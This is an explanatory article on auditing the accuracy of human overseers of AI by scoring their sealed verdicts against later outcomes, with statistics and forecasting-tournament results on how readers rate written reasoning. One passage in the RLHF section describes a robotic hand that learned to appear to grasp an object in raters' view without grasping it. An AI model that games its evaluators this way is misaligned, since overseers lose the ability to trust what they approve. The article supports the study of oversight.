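# Using delayed real-world outcomes to audit the accuracy of human overseers

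## How late outcomes can check a human overseer

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people judge what AI systems produce before anyone relies on it. A radiologist confirms or overrules a program's reading of a scan, a programmer merges or refuses code that an AI agent wrote, and a paid rater marks one of two chatbot replies as better. An *overseer* is a person whose judgment of an AI system's output decides whether others accept, reward or use it.

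Overseers usually have to judge an output before anyone can know whether it is right. In many fields the answer becomes known later, when a biopsy result comes back, the date named in a forecast passes, or a program crashes or keeps running. The fact that settles the question is its *outcome*, and the question *resolves* when the outcome is known. In an *outcome audit*, auditors record overseers' judgments before the question resolves and score them against the outcome afterward.

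Organisations often prefer to check their experts by having other experts critique the work. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, encountered this preference in the US intelligence agencies, where many people resisted scoring analysts' forecasts. They argue that in other complex fields, experts who assess themselves only through critical review frequently draw lessons that measurement shows to be wrong. Scoring can also reflect well on experts, as it did when the three researchers scored the forecasts in ten intelligence products and found that events the analysts had described in more confident language happened more often.

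### What depends on the overseer

A company that puts an AI agent to work rarely leaves it entirely alone. It lets some of the agent's work through and sends the rest to a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a paper from the company Scale AI, express the reliability of such an arrangement as, in essence,

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases that go through unreviewed, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that come out right once the person has dealt with them. Suppose the agent handles 60% of cases alone and gets 80% of them right, and the company wants 76% of all its cases right. The unreviewed work contributes 48 percentage points. The reviewers must supply the other 28 from the remaining 40% of cases, so they have to succeed 70% of the time.

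Chatrath and colleagues compute a break-even figure of this kind, with an allowance for sampling error, that a company can hold its reviewers to. The weak point is h, which a company can either measure or simply assume. Assuming it is tempting when nobody has run the human review on the test cases. In a trial of 16 AI systems on 750 audits of clinical records, two systems were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time on their own, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's to reach a target of 76%. Those workloads depend on how accurate the reviewers are assumed to be, and an outcome audit can replace that assumption with a measurement.

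Overseers also shape AI systems before release. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the reward model learns what people approve of, which can differ from what is good, and that training can widen the gap. In one of their examples, researchers tried to train a robotic hand to grasp an object, using ratings from people who saw only flat images of its attempts. The hand learned to place itself in the raters' line of sight to the object instead of reaching for it, because the two looked the same on screen.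 Unlike a reviewer who lets one bad report through, raters who wrongly approve a kind of behaviour teach a system to repeat it.

### Reasoning, answers and consequences

An overseer may be judging how an AI system reasoned, what it concluded, or what will happen if somebody acts on the conclusion. For example, a system might read a chest X-ray, write out an argument (its *rationale*), conclude that the patient has pneumonia and recommend an antibiotic. The diagnosis can be right even if the rationale is careless, and a correctly diagnosed patient can still do badly, perhaps because of an allergy that nobody had noted.

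Each of these needs its own evidence. A laboratory culture can settle the diagnosis. The patient's recovery is evidence about the treatment, though some patients recover without any. No later event directly settles whether the rationale was sound, but auditors can usefully check whether the rationales that overseers rated highly accompanied right answers more often than the others did.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) raises a general objection to grading decisions by their results. The result of a choice depends partly on uncertain events that the decision-maker does not control. Results measure the quality of a decision only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision-maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. The objection is fair, so an audit's claims should be narrow. An audit can establish how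 often a person's verdicts on answers matched the truth over many cases, but not that any one approval was wise.

### The audit, step by step

Suppose an AI system warns a manufacturer's buyers which suppliers will deliver late, and a purchasing manager approves or rejects each warning.

The auditors first write down that the order is late if the warehouse log shows any of its parts still missing at midnight on 31 March. If they leave this vague, someone will have to decide in April whether a delivery that was 95% complete counts as late, already knowing what the manager thought.

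The manager then gives a verdict on each warning, preferably with a probability that the warning is right. The auditors store both, along with the date and a copy of what the manager was looking at.

Next they seal the record, so that the manager cannot revise a verdict and nobody who will help establish the outcome can see it. Where several overseers judge the same outputs, none sees the others' answers. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes thorough sealing in a different kind of check, where the correct labels already existed. Three reviewers examined 400 pairs of test cases without seeing the reference answers, the AI models' judgments or each other's replies. They saw the existing labels for the edited cases only after settling their disagreements.

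The auditors then wait until a date they chose at the start. Cases still open on that date stay in the tally as unresolved. Dropping them can bias the result, since disputed deliveries may well take longer to settle than undisputed ones.

When the date comes, someone who has not seen the verdicts reads the warehouse log and records what happened. A clerk who knew that the manager had approved a warning might read an ambiguous entry in the manager's favour.

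The auditors score the verdicts against the outcomes only at this stage, using a rule that they also fixed beforehand. Chatrath and colleagues do the same with policies for human review. They freeze the policy before anyone examines the test outcomes, and any later change requires a fresh set of cases.

Even in a well-sealed audit, the manager's verdict can change the outcome used to check it. If the manager approves a warning and the buyers then telephone the supplier, the parts may arrive on time because of the warning, and auditors will count a sound warning as a false alarm. Auditors can avoid this by choosing outcomes that the verdict cannot influence, or by withholding the verdicts from the buyers in a sample of cases.

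### Why the judgment has to come first

Experiments in psychology give good reasons to distrust what overseers say when they are shown old outputs, told how things turned out, and asked what they would have said at the time, though this method would be much quicker.

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) contains the classic demonstration of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to judge a result as having been more likely after being told it happened. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, followed by four possible results. Some students were also told that one of the four had happened, whether or not it had. All of them estimated how likely each result had been, given the passage. Students who were told no result put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, while those told that the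 British had won put it at 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, students who were told a result rated it as more likely than students who were told none, by 10.8 percentage points on average. When Fischhoff asked another group to answer as they would have without knowing the result, the difference was still 9.2 points.

People misremember their own forecasts as well. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the probabilities of possible events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People recalled higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened, and lower ones for events that had not happened.

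Later attempts to replicate the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success from 2021, with 890 participants and a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures from 2024 and 2025. The strength of hindsight bias among, say, experienced code reviewers is therefore unknown, but an auditor who holds a dated, sealed verdict does not need to estimate it.

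*Outcome bias* makes a decision seem better or worse because of its result, even when the evaluator knows the probabilities. It differs from hindsight bias, which changes how likely the result seems to have been. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician chose a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. In a later experiment with gambles, a man passed up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

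Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said they should not, yet those seven still showed the bias. Eight people is a very small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass scenario with 692 people online and also found the effect among participants who thought outcomes should not count. The overall effect was larger than in the original, at 0.77 to 1.10 standard deviations compared with 0.21 to 0.53. Part of the increase may come from the design, since each person now saw only one version of the story and had no earlier rating to remember and repeat. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, treat outcome bias and hindsight bias as independent effects. If they are right, guarding against one will not remove the other.

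Ratings of reasoning therefore need to be sealed before the outcome is known, just as verdicts on answers do, because an expert who grades a rationale after the forecast has failed will tend to find fault with it. For the same reason, a manager should be slow to dismiss an overseer over one conspicuous mistake.

Baron and Hershey explain that outcomes are still evidence. When someone judging a decision has no better way to find out what the decision-maker knew, a bad result can be a clue. Results over many similar decisions also reveal the underlying odds, just as drawing many cards from an unfamiliar deck reveals what share of it is red. An outcome audit provides this second kind of evidence.

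### Scoring the verdicts

Suppose an overseer judges 1,000 AI answers, of which 800 later turn out to be correct. The overseer approves 680 of the correct answers and 100 of the 200 wrong ones.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 680 | 100 | 780 |
| Rejected | 120 | 100 | 220 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all outputs that are correct, here 80%. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct outputs that the overseer approves, here 680 of 800, or 85%. *Specificity* is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, here 100 of 200, or 50%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of approved outputs that turn out to be correct, here 680 of 780, or 87.2%. Doctors use the same terms in screening for disease, where sensitivity is the share of ill people the test flags, specificity is the share of healthy people it clears, and positive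 predictive value is the share of flagged people who are ill.

Someone who uses only the approved answers gets 87.2% right instead of 80%, but 120 of the 220 rejected answers were also right. The overseer made 780 correct verdicts (680 approvals and 100 rejections), fewer than the 800 that approving everything would have produced. The rejections kept out 100 wrong answers and threw away 120 right ones, so they were still worth making if a wrong answer does more than 1.2 times as much harm as a right one does good. That is surely true for a drug dose, but probably not for a list of film recommendations.

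Positive predictive value is the figure that users care about, and it is also the easiest to misread, because it depends on the base rate. With b for the base rate,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

If the same overseer, with the same sensitivity and specificity, moved to a system that was right only half the time, 63% of the approved answers would be right. With a system that was right 95% of the time, the figure would be 97%. A high percentage of correct approvals may therefore reflect the system's accuracy more than the overseer's skill.

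The *correlation* between verdicts and outcomes summarizes the table in one number between −1 and 1, where 0 means the verdicts carry no information about the outcomes and 1 means they always match. Here it is 0.34. Correlation also works when overseers score on a scale instead of answering yes or no.

When overseers state probabilities, auditors can use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. An overseer who gives an answer a 90% chance of being right scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. In the example, anyone who stated the base rate of 80% every time would average 0.16. An overseer who said 87% for each approved answer and 55% for each rejected one, the shares that were actually right, would average 0.14. If the overseer treated every verdict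 as certain, the average would be 0.22, so the same verdicts can score better or worse than the base rate depending on how confidently the overseer states them.

*Inter-rater agreement* is how often two people who judge the same output give the same verdict. It is popular partly because it can be measured without knowing the outcome. Some agreement happens by chance. Two overseers who each approved 78% of answers at random would agree about 66% of the time. Statisticians therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If two overseers with that same approval rate agreed on 80% of answers, their kappa would be 0.42. Even overseers who agree perfectly may both be fooled by the same fluent mistake.

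### When only the approved answers resolve

The table assumes that the auditors learn the outcomes of all 1,000 answers, but very often they learn only the outcomes of those the overseer let through. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a lending company whose loan officers decided on applications. The company could find out whether an applicant would repay only if an officer approved the loan. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, gave this problem its usual name in machine learning. They use the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. *Selective outcomes* is a plainer name for the same problem.

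In the worked example, selective outcomes would leave the auditors with 680 right approvals, 100 wrong ones, and 220 rejected answers whose outcomes are unknown. They could report that 87.2% of approved answers were right, but not whether the overseer had contributed anything to that figure, because the approvals would look the same whether the rejected answers were right or wrong. If all 220 rejected answers were wrong, the base rate was 68%, the overseer approved every correct answer, and specificity was 69%. If all 220 were right, the base rate was 90%, the overseer caught none of the wrong answers, and the approved answers were slightly less accurate than the full set.

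Researchers have made this mistake when evaluating both people and algorithms. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that testing credit-lending algorithms on approved applicants misrepresents their accuracy for everyone who applies. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* examines three studies of whether police officers can recognise drug impairment. In two of them, the researchers ran toxicology tests only on people whom officers had judged to be impaired, so they could not detect cases where officers had missed an impaired person.

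Medical statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias, and its direction is known. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example of a screening programme with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those prove to have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have the disease. Calculated from the biopsied patients alone, sensitivity is 91% and specificity is 58%. But at the rate of 5 in 40, about 50 of the 400 patients with normal scans would have the disease, and the biopsies found only 5 of them. Weighting each group by its full size lowers sensitivity to 57% and raises specificity to 91%.

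The remedy is to follow up a random sample of the rejections. Suppose the auditors draw 55 of the 220 rejected answers at random and find that 30 were right. Since they checked one in four, they count each result four times, which recovers the 120 right and 100 wrong answers in the table. If they combined the 55 results with those for the approved answers without this weighting, they would get a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 20%. The draw has to be random because people who pick cases to recheck tend to pick the doubtful ones. The auditors should also apply the same test of truth to rejections as to approvals. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, warns that when two groups get different reference tests and the tests disagree, the resulting error can be in either direction.

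With a sample of only 55, the share of right answers among the rejections could plausibly lie anywhere between 41% and 68%, which puts sensitivity between roughly 82% and 88% and specificity between 42% and 56%. The estimates become much less certain when the follow-up finds only a few overlooked cases. In Cronin and Vickers' example of 500 patients, finding one diseased patient instead of two among the 40 normal scans raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. One patient in 500 should not change the estimate that much. They conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate when there are few missed cases. The practical answer is to follow up more rejections.

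Sometimes nobody can follow up the rejections. A court, for example, will not release defendants at random to see what they do. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that two overseers can still be compared. Suppose answers are assigned to them at random, and out of 1,000 each, the first approves 680 right answers and 100 wrong ones, while the second approves 700 right and 90 wrong. Both received about the same number of right answers, so the second must have rejected about 20 fewer of them. The second also approved 10 fewer wrong answers, which makes about 30 fewer errors in total, whatever the share of right answers. This gives the difference between their error rates, but not either rate itself. The paper applies the method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the researchers randomised whether the judge saw an algorithm's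 recommendation. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The method works only if the recommendation affects a defendant's conduct solely through the judge's decision.

### Luck, unreliable raters and the number of cases

Even with every outcome in hand, an overseer's measured skill will usually look weaker than it is. Random error in either of two measurements pulls the correlation between them towards zero. Psychologists call this attenuation, and the formula goes back to Charles Spearman in 1904:

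observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the outcomes)

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences rather than noise, which for outcomes means luck. Researchers can estimate the reliability of ratings from how closely two people's scores for the same outputs correspond.

Chance can greatly weaken the correlation between an overseer's ratings and real outcomes. Suppose half of a set of forecasts have a 60% chance of coming true and the other half have an 80% chance. Even if an overseer knew exactly which were which, their ratings would correlate with the outcomes at only 0.22, because about 95% of the variation in outcomes is due to chance. Now suppose a human overseer's ratings are half noise (a reliability of 0.5), and the quality they are trying to rate correlates at 0.45 with the true chances.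 The expected correlation between ratings and outcomes is then 0.45 × √(0.5 × 0.048), or 0.07. Averaging the ratings of four such overseers would raise the reliability to 0.8 but the correlation to just 0.09, because averaging reduces the noise in the ratings but not the chance in the outcomes.

A researcher can rearrange the formula to estimate what the correlation would be without the noise. Schumacker explains in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that this correction helps to show whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two things are unrelated, but that it does not improve the measures or their power to predict. A manager who has to act on one overseer's marks tomorrow is therefore still working with the uncorrected correlation of 0.07.

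Small correlations take many cases to detect. The usual target is 80% *power*, meaning that if the correlation is real, the study has a four-in-five chance of finding it statistically significant at the 5% level. For a correlation r, the number of cases required is approximately

N = (2.80 / C)² + 3, where C = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

and 2.80 is the sum of the two standard normal values that go with 5% significance and 80% power. The 0.34 of the worked example needs fewer than 70 resolved cases. A correlation of 0.07 needs about 1,600.

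Those cases have to be independent. Chatrath and colleagues insist that repeated runs of an AI agent on one task do not count as new tasks, and that cases sharing a patient, a customer or a site must be treated as a cluster. The same applies to overseers. If 16 people each rate the same 100 forecasts, the auditors have 1,600 ratings but only 100 outcomes, and one surprising event can make all 16 people look inaccurate at once. With 100 independent cases, a study would detect a correlation of 0.07 only about one time in ten, so failing to find one would be very weak evidence that the overseers cannot tell good answers from bad.

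## Readers' ratings of written reasoning in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments avoid several difficulties of outcome audits. Participants give probabilities for world events, often with written reasons, and the organisers fix in advance how and when each question will resolve. Nobody's opinion of a forecast or its reasoning affects the outcome or whether the organisers learn it. If readers rate the reasoning while a question is open, researchers can later check whether higher-rated reasoning came with more accurate forecasts.

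Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, made this check on two large collections of ratings. They mainly aimed to test an automatic way of scoring rationales and used human readers as a comparison, but the readers are more similar to human overseers.

### The ACE tournament

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams competed, and the data come from the winner, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of forecasters. One question was whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. On 20 December 2013, a forecaster put the chance at 2%, explaining that time was running out and that Kim had shown no willingness to discuss nuclear weapons, which the United States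 wanted on the agenda.

Rationales were optional, and many were empty. The phrase "Affirming prior forecast" appeared more than 37,000 times. Karvetski and colleagues therefore kept only each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question, and only if it had at least ten words. That left 55,463 rationales with a median length of 35 words.

The researchers measured the accuracy of a single forecast by comparing its Brier score with the crowd's, using the median of the previous 11 forecasts on the question as the crowd's forecast. Suppose the median was 20%, a forecaster said 10%, and the event did not happen. The crowd's score would be 0.04 and the forecaster's 0.01, so the forecaster would beat the crowd by 0.03. With this comparison, people don't look skilful merely because they answered easy questions. To measure a person's accuracy, the researchers compared the person's score on each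 question with other forecasters' scores on it, and averaged the results over a season.

### What the readers did

In the fourth season, the organisers showed selected rationales, as "tips", to forecasters on a parallel site. These readers had already made forecasts on the same questions. They saw each rationale but not the probability that went with it, rated its usefulness from 1 to 5, and could then revise their forecast.

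The scale rated how well rationales used a ten-item checklist called CHAMPS KNOW, which the Good Judgment Project taught its forecasters. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues list the items in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. They include working out how often similar events have happened, sharing the evidence found, explaining any statistical model, identifying the powerful people involved and what they might do, and considering rare events that would upset expectations. A rating of 1 meant that the rationale did not use the checklist, and 5 meant that it integrated the checklist very well.

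After dropping rationales with fewer than three ratings, Karvetski and colleagues had 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales, or about 11 each, on 87 questions. The rated rationales averaged 133 words, compared with 60 in the full collection, but the accompanying forecasts were about as accurate as the rest.

ACE readers did not see the forecasters' probabilities, whereas someone overseeing an AI system normally sees the answer they are approving. A reader might admire an argument that a coup was unlikely without knowing that its writer had given the coup a 45% chance. The ratings therefore test whether people can recognise the kind of reasoning that accompanies accurate forecasts, but not whether they can tell a good forecast from a bad one when they see both the probability and the argument.

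### Ratings and accuracy

The average rating of a rationale had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of its forecast. With more than 5,000 rationales, this is statistically distinguishable from zero, but it accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in accuracy.

The automatic method did better. The researchers drew up sixty patterns of reasoning, each described in ordinary language. "Statistical Reasoning", for example, means using past occurrences or data to inform the forecast, and "Simplification Bias" means reducing a complex situation to a simplistic view. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, scored every rationale 0, 1 or 2 on each pattern. The researchers then used a regression to combine the pattern scores into a composite score, weighting each pattern by how well it predicted accuracy. With weights fitted on the first three seasons, the composite correlated with accuracy at 0.23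 on the rated rationales from the fourth.

The composite had several advantages over the readers, so its better result does not show that a language model reads rationales three times as well as people do. The composite was built using the outcomes of more than 28,000 earlier forecasts, while the readers applied a checklist. GPT-4o was also given the probability, so it could assess whether the probability matched the rationale, which the readers could not do. That pattern had the largest positive weight in the composite for the full tournament. GPT-4o's training data also ran to October 2023, long after the ACE questions had resolved, so the data may have included some of the answers. The comparison does show that the rationales and probabilities together contained information about accuracy that the readers' ratings mostly missed.

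Nothing predicts the accuracy of a single forecast very well, because so much of the outcome is chance. Karvetski and colleagues measured how well several indicators predicted accuracy from one season to the next. A forecaster's accuracy in the previous season correlated with the accuracy of a single new forecast at only 0.13, the composite at 0.16, and the length of the rationale at 0.03. The readers' 0.07 is poor, but less so than it first appears, since it is about half the correlation for a forecaster's track record. This comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different selections of forecasts.

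Much of the chance cancels out over many forecasts. Among the 141 forecasters with at least ten rated rationales, a person's average rating correlated with their accuracy over the season at 0.40. The composite reached 0.50, but with so few people the difference could be luck (p = .097). Among the 242 forecasters with at least five rated rationales, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.48 (p = .028). Among the 409 with at least one, they were 0.26 and 0.42 (p < .001). The composite was probably better at identifying good forecasters, but the readers' ratings were clearly not random.

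In another test, the researchers took the first thirty forecasts on a question and kept only the ten or twenty that ranked best on some indicator, to see whether the smaller group's combined forecast would be more accurate. Accuracy improved most clearly when they selected forecasters by past accuracy or by the average composite score of their rationales. It helped little to select individual forecasts by the composite score of each rationale.

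### What readers rewarded

Karvetski and colleagues found that readers tended to give longer rationales higher ratings. The square root of a rationale's word count had a correlation of 0.62 with its average rating. Length had almost no relation to accuracy, with a correlation of −0.03 among the rated rationales and less than 0.01 in absolute value in the full collection.

A factual tone mattered about as much. The pattern "Fact Based", which describes a rationale made up mostly of verifiable details, data or cited sources, correlated with ratings at 0.64. Readers were right to favor factual rationales, which tended to come with better forecasts, but they favored them too much. In a regression that included all the patterns and length, being fact-based added little to the prediction of accuracy but a great deal to the prediction of ratings.

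Extreme confidence, by contrast, was strongly tied to accuracy but not to ratings. A rationale has this pattern if the writer states that an event will or will not happen, or calls the outcome nearly certain. It had the largest weight of any pattern in the regression on accuracy, and the weight was negative. Its weight in the regression on ratings was close to zero. Part of this difference may arise because GPT-4o could see when a forecaster had said 99% and the readers could not. But the rationales often express certainty in words too, and readers barely marked them down for it.

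Readers tended to like the patterns that went with accuracy, but they weighted them poorly. When each pattern was taken alone, its correlation with readers' ratings and its correlation with accuracy were themselves correlated at 0.45 across patterns. That figure fell to 0.06 for the weights from the two regressions, which separate each pattern's contribution from the others'. For example, one rationale might spend 300 words on dates, officials and news reports and conclude that a government will certainly fall. Another might say in thirty words that only two such governments have fallen in the past decade and that six weeks remain. On these weights, readers would probably prefer the long one, though the short one has more of what goes with accuracy.

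An earlier analysis of the same kind of tips, *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* (Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2017), suggests that length is probably a proxy for thoroughness when writers have no strong incentive to write at length. The checklist may have strengthened the effect, since covering ten items takes space.

During the fourth season, the organisers told some forecasters that they would be judged on how well their rationales followed the checklist. In the regression by Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, this added about 21 words to a rationale and 0.04 standard deviations to accuracy. Working in a team added only about 9 words but 0.18 standard deviations. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) describes a ten-month tournament with more than a thousand randomly assigned forecasters. In it, Chang, Atanasov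 and colleagues argue that holding people responsible for outcomes has long-term benefits in uncertain, changing conditions, although earlier research had warned against it.

Rewarding the composite would not necessarily be safer. The Good Judgment Project had randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability, and Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who received it with 199 who did not. The trained group's rationales contained more statistical reasoning and more facts, as the training intended, but the two groups were almost equally accurate. Other analyses of the tournament found that training improved accuracy, so the small difference here may be a quirk of the sample. Still, people can evidently learn to write more like good forecasters without forecasting noticeably better.

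The length of rationales predicted the accuracy of forecasters better than the accuracy of single forecasts. Across the tournament, the typical length of a forecaster's rationales correlated at 0.24 with their accuracy over a season. A plausible reason is that people who put effort into writing tend to be better forecasters, even though their longest rationales do not come with their best forecasts. A reader who simply favoured long rationales would then have some success in picking out good forecasters. This may partly explain why ratings predicted the accuracy of people so much better than that of single forecasts.

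These results should be applied to AI systems with caution because people wrote all of the rationales. A language model can write 500 words as easily as 50, so the length of its answer is not evidence of diligence. Trusting long rationales helped readers modestly in the tournament, but it would not help them judge a model's answers. However, readers might be more suspicious of fluent writing from a machine than from a person, and the tournament data cannot show which effect would be stronger.

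### Whether persuasive tips helped

ACE readers could change their own forecasts after rating a tip, much as an overseer might act on an AI system's advice. Schwartz and colleagues used these changes to test whether the tips that readers valued improved their forecasts. Of 8,498 tips, 4,317 led at least one reader to change a forecast. For each of these tips, the researchers recorded how often the change made the reader's forecast more accurate.

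A tip's average rating correlated at 0.45 with its persuasiveness, measured by how often readers changed their forecasts after seeing it. But neither ratings (0.01) nor persuasiveness (0.06) correlated much with whether those changes were improvements. Longer tips tended to be rated higher (0.59) and, less strongly, to be more persuasive (0.24), but length had almost no correlation with improvement (0.02).

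These near-zero figures partly reflect noisy data, because many tips had prompted only one change, and a single change can turn out well by luck. However, when Schwartz and colleagues trained a statistical model on the wording of the tips and tested it on 500 tips that had each prompted more than three changes, its predictions correlated with improvement at 0.21. Tips that helped readers more often contained words such as "no" and "unlikely", and conjunctions such as "though" and "whereas". Tips that readers overrated more often mentioned news articles and included quotations and numbers. The researchers searched through more than a thousand words, phrases and grammatical features, so the individual examples are best treated as hypotheses for further work.

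The readers were also experienced forecasters with a direct interest in improving their own scores, so they had a strong reason to distinguish useful reasoning from merely impressive reasoning.

### Weak rationales are easier to recognise

Ratings were related to accuracy mainly at the low end of the scale, which the average correlation does not show. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the 5,190 rationales into nine equal groups by average rating. Forecasts in the lowest-rated group scored an average of 0.10 worse than the crowd, and those in the third-lowest group scored 0.05 worse. Above that group, forecasts did not detectably improve with higher ratings. The differences within the middle three groups (p = .89) and within the top three (p = .92) were well within the range of chance.

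Like the human ratings, the composite was mainly useful for identifying the worst forecasts, and it did so more accurately. Forecasts in its lowest group scored 0.18 worse than the crowd, and those in its third-lowest group scored 0.05 worse. Unlike the human ratings, the composite also showed small differences in the higher groups, of about 0.03 in both the middle and the top three groups.

One likely explanation is that poor reasoning has visible faults. Rationales that relied on gut feeling, vague generalities or a single favoured piece of evidence tended to accompany worse forecasts, and readers marked them down. Among rationales without these faults, readers had to rely on other differences, and they were impressed by length and factual detail, which are poor guides to which of two competent forecasts will be closer to the truth.

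The scoring rule may have contributed too. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 10% chance and the event does not happen. Even a perfect forecast of 0% beats the crowd by only 0.01, while a forecast of 60% loses to it by 0.35. When the crowd is already nearly right, a forecast can score much worse than the crowd but only slightly better, so any method of picking out the best forecasts would look weak.

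This pattern suggests that ratings would help an overseer more in screening out the worst work than in choosing the best, though the benefit would be modest. The average rated forecast was 0.06 worse than the crowd, so discarding the lowest-rated ninth would remove forecasts only 0.04 worse than average.

### A second tournament with different results

Findings from one tournament and one checklist might not hold elsewhere, so Karvetski and colleagues repeated the comparison with data from Team Dynamics, an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute. In that experiment, 3,143 people forecast quantities instead of yes-or-no events. For each of 24 questions, they gave a middle estimate, a lower figure that they thought the true value had a 25% chance of falling below, and an upper figure that they thought it had a 25% chance of exceeding. Other participants later rated the rationales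 from 1 to 5 for how helpful they were in updating the raters' own forecasts. All the questions resolved in the summer of 2025, so GPT-4o could not have learned the answers in training. The researchers kept the composite's weights from ACE and changed only the wording of five patterns to suit forecasts of quantities.

| | Number | Human ratings | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, single forecasts | 5,190 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
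| ACE, forecasters | 141 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Team Dynamics, single forecasts | 42,809 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Team Dynamics, forecasters | 2,221 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

*Correlations with accuracy*

The human ratings were now slightly better than the composite on single forecasts, though the composite was still better on forecasters. Readers can do much better than the 0.07 in the ACE result, so that number does not represent the general accuracy of human judgment about reasoning.

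The readers' preferences had changed less than their success. The square root of word count was again one of the strongest correlates of their ratings, at 0.53, followed by a factual tone at 0.43. A model trained to predict the ACE ratings also predicted the new ones, with a correlation of 0.54. The preference for long, factual rationales is therefore not specific to the CHAMPS KNOW checklist.

Several differences between the studies could explain why the ratings were more informative in Team Dynamics. Its readers rated how much a rationale helped with their own forecast, while ACE readers were also thinking about a checklist. The simpler task might have encouraged Team Dynamics readers to look for relevant information, although the ACE tips that changed people's minds were hardly more likely to improve their forecasts.

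The outcomes were also more informative. A single yes-or-no result depends heavily on luck, but an actual price shows how close a price estimate came. The researchers scored each Team Dynamics forecast by its rank among all forecasts on the same question, which also removes the limit on how far a good forecast can stand out. With this scoring, human ratings separated more accurate forecasts from less accurate ones throughout the range, including among the best-rated, which supports the idea that scoring had hidden some of the ACE readers' skill. Scoring cannot fully explain the weakness at the top, because the composite still separated forecasts mostly at the bottom of the range. The composite's overall correlation also did not rise with the better outcomes, though applying it to new questions may have made it somewhat less accurate.

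The selection of rationales also differed. According to Schwartz and colleagues, ACE forecasters chose which of their tips to mark as potentially useful to others. If few careless rationales got through, raters would have had less variation in quality to detect. However, the composite did slightly better on the rated tips than on the full ACE collection, where it reached 0.19. The readers may also have had different information. Karvetski and colleagues state that ACE readers could not see the probabilities, but not whether Team Dynamics readers could see the forecasts. If they could, some of the improvement would come from judging the numbers rather than the reasoning.

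No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so the cause is still unknown. The small lead of 0.19 over 0.16 also deserves little weight. The researchers report it as highly significant (p < .001), but their test treats the 42,809 rationales as independent even though these concern only 24 questions, and a different 24 might well reverse the order.

In Team Dynamics, the correlation between readers' ratings and the composite was only 0.26, so an organisation could gain by using both. By the standard formula for two predictors, the best combination of the two would have correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at about 0.22. In ACE, adding the ratings would have left the composite's correlation of 0.23 practically unchanged.

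### What averaging more readers buys

ACE readers often disagreed with one another. Among 850 pairs of readers who had rated at least 100 of the same rationales, the average correlation between the two readers' ratings was 0.33. When Karvetski and colleagues split the scale into ratings above 3 and all others, pairs agreed 68.6% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was just 0.12.

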